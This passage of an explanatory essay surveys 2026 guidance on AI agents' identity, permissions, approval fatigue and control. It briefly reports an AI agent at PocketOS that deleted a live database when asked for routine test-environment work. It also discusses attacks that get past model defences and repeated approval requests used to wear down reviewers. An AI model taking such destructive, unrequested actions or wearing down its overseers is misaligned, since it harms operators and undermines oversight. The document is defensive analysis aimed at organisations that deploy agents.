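The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend all of these without separating the two kinds. They advise operators to score how far each agent can be trusted and to lower the score when it behaves oddly. They also recommend testing agents under different conditions, including a change of model, and keeping an earlier version to return to. But they don't say what happens to the score when the model changes, so the operator has to decide what score a new version should start with.

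Suppose the company lets the procurement agent pay suppliers without approval after 3,000 payments with no errors, which puts the upper bound on its error rate at 0.1%. The agent makes 20 payments a day. If the company keeps the score when a new model version arrives, the new version will pay suppliers unsupervised from its first day, based on a different model's record. If the company resets the score to zero, the agent will need 150 days to qualify again, and another version will probably have replaced it by then. The company could instead count each old payment as a tenth of a new one, though that fraction would be a guess. The new version would then start with the equivalent of 300 error-free payments and an upper bound of 1%.

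Treating good and bad records differently would be safer. Each new version would start with only the permissions that the company could tolerate in an untested agent, even if its predecessor had a good record. A bad record would carry over until the new version had passed tests on whatever went wrong. This would sometimes be unfair to an improved model, but wrongly restricting a good agent usually does less harm than wrongly trusting a bad one.

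The drawback is that staff may have to approve payments indefinitely. At five minutes each, approving 20 payments a day takes an hour and forty minutes. A company that finds this too expensive will be tempted to keep using the old score.

The agencies also say that phased deployment limits the risk until operators and users understand the agent's limitations. This reason still applies after an update, but less strongly, because staff who have learned to spot a suspicious order or reverse a payment can still do so when the model changes. The company could therefore move through the phases faster with each new version, but it shouldn't skip them.

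### NIST's questions about agent identity

The US standards institute, NIST, has focused on how to identify agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The paper, a draft from February, consists largely of questions.

An agent's identity can be fixed or last only for one task. With a fixed identity, the agent can build a track record under one name, but the identity may stay valid long after anyone needs it. Task identities expire, but the agent's record is then spread across thousands of names. The retailer could give each instance a short-lived identity that includes its operator, model version and prompt. It could then cut off one instance and still combine the results from all instances with the same set-up.

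Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. For example, the retailer's agent might find that many duplicates come from an old ordering system it can't open. If it had access from the start, it would usually hold a privilege it didn't need, but if it had to request access, someone would have to judge the request.

An agent can also produce sensitive information by combining data it has permission to read. For example, an agent with separate permissions to read customers' addresses and their requests to pause deliveries could list the homes whose owners are away. The paper asks how to judge the sensitivity of such combinations and whether the user has a right to see the result.

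The project concentrates on agents inside organisations, where the operator has more control. It will initially leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help JPMorgan decide which customers' agents to admit.

Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper, said in the conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites more on a rolling basis. Kotz's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. At PocketOS, such a log would have shown a request for routine work in the test environment next to a command that deleted the live database.

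NIST's August post on weak identity practices also describes standards that could make permissions more precise. With Rich Authorization Requests, the procurement agent could ask for permission to pay one supplier up to $800, where an older token might just allow "payments". Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to carry the limits from one agent to the next when work is passed on, so that each agent receives no more authority than its part requires. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post on agent identity, followed in October.

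### Control overlays and the term "SI"

NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. An *overlay* selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes overlays for five use cases, including single agents and several agents working together.

NIST has not released a draft of either agent overlay. In January 2026 it published an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. That outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), puts agents in the last of five planned volumes, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027. Developers will have replaced today's models many times by then, so the overlays will be most useful if their controls don't depend on how a particular model behaves.

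The project changed its name because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST's "SI agents" are the same as AI agents. The new term is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but NIST applies it to agents that manage calendars. NIST hasn't altered its older documents, and some other agencies still write "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Anyone looking for federal guidance will need to search for both terms.

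PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity.

### Approval fatigue

An agent that starts with narrow permissions will often have to ask for more. NIST warns that this leads to "consent fatigue", in which users who see too many requests click "allow" without thinking so that the work can continue. It compares this to a known attack on logins, in which an attacker who already has the password keeps sending approval requests to the victim's phone until the victim accepts one. An approval given without thinking also leaves a misleading record that a person authorised something they never considered.

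NIST gives no measurements. The best available figure is still from Anthropic, whose paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. That shows poor reviewing but not necessarily fatigue, since some testers may not have understood the commands or cared about the outcome. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to give some reviewers many requests and others few, then compare the share of dangerous requests each group refused.

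Repeated requests make even a careful reviewer more likely to approve a dangerous action. Suppose an attacker can make the procurement agent ask again after each refusal, and the reviewer judges each request independently. A reviewer who refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests will approve at least one of two such requests about 98% of the time. One who refuses 90% will still approve at least one of ten about 65% of the time. A refusal should therefore block that action for the rest of the task and alert someone besides the reviewer. The six agencies' guidance would support the alert, because it gives priority to investigating high-risk actions that reviewers have refused.

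NIST mentions an approved "flight plan" as one remedy, which reduces the number of approval requests. The retailer's employee might approve a plan that lets the agent merge duplicates among 4,000 records but not delete or export any. Separate software would then stop the agent if it tried anything else. The employee makes one careful decision instead of many hurried ones, but has to foresee what could go wrong, and a vague plan such as "clean up the records" would permit almost anything.

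Some agents can ask the user questions during a task, which helps when an instruction is ambiguous. But an agent might ask for a password, and if the user types it in, the agent can act as that user. NIST notes that under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, these questions should not be used to collect sensitive information. A company should have a separate login page for passwords, so that staff have no reason to give one to an agent.

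### Treating models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would give models less trust from the start. Nadella (2026) argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay posted on X on 10 October, that companies should treat every advanced model as a possible insider risk. He reasons that any capable actor with access to important systems, malicious or not, can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and that engineers can't trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights as they can trace an ordinary program's behaviour to its code.

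Nadella wants companies to assume that a model is compromised and to keep the controls on its access and actions outside it, Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. No model should check its own work, and no important outcome should depend on a single model. Companies should test the whole system continuously, keep tamper-proof evidence of every meaningful action and be able to audit it without relying on the model. They should also disclose failures to the people affected. A developer's assurances don't relieve a company of responsibility.

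These principles suit agents without a track record because none of them requires the company to know how a model has behaved before. Nadella writes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". Microsoft sells both AI models and software for managing access, so it would benefit if companies took this advice, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

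Two of his proposals may have limited effect. He says an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. That would help with an agent that works for hours, but not with one that acts as fast as the agent at PocketOS. He also wants companies to be able to reproduce how an outcome came about without relying on the model's account. A good log can show which actions an agent took and in what order, but not why. Running the agent again may not help either, since the six agencies note that identical prompts can lead to different actions.

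Others place more weight on ordinary identity controls. NIST says many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades, and urges organisations to compare their current practices with existing standards. Flanagan (2026) similarly writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that much of the discussion at an internet-standards meeting in San Francisco wasn't new, and that AI brings back poorly solved problems at greater speed and scale.

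The PocketOS deletion and the Instagram attacks give this view a good deal of support, since ordinary access controls would have prevented both.

But existing controls may not be enough, even if organisations apply them. NIST calls them a foundation and expects the standards to change. Technology Policy Institute (2026) finds a similar consensus in responses to a separate NIST request about securing agents, that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. A commenter on NIST's August post objects more sharply that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. The retailer's agent, for example, could merge the wrong records without exceeding its permissions.

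Several companies whose responses the institute summarises, including CrowdStrike and Perplexity, want at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Another response cites attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time, which is a strong reason not to rely on the model to refuse.

Nadella's position is closer to NIST's than the language of insider risk suggests. He also says that companies have known for decades how to establish identity, limit privileges and log activity. They still differ on how much more a company should do once an agent has the right identity and permissions. The retailer needs to give each instance a separate identity and also check the merged records, which no identity system will do.

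### Which documents bind anyone

The six-agency guidance is not binding. The agencies describe it as general material, not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. NIST's concept paper is only a draft, and Nadella's essay imposes no duty on Microsoft's customers.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is also voluntary. Its ten practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use such agents. They include notifying the government of incidents and strengthening containment before restarting an agent. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent breaches its operator's rules or safeguards through significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. The PocketOS deletion seems to fit this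 definition. The attack on the procurement agent does not, because an attacker directed the agent's actions, so a company that reported only control incidents would leave it out.

SP 800-53 has more force because a mandatory federal standard, FIPS 200, requires US government agencies to choose security controls from its catalogue. Once NIST has written an overlay for agents, it could affect how those agencies protect their systems, but a private retailer could ignore it unless a contract said otherwise. The executive order's instruction on terminology already binds federal agencies, but it doesn't change what an agent may do.

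The six agencies' guidance is voluntary, but a large customer or an insurer could require the retailer by contract to follow it. Some of it would be easy to enforce, since an auditor can check whether each agent has its own identity and whether the database blocks agents that aren't on the registry. A clause limiting agents to low-risk tasks would be much harder to enforce, because the guidance doesn't define "low-risk" and the retailer could argue that tidying a customer database qualifies.
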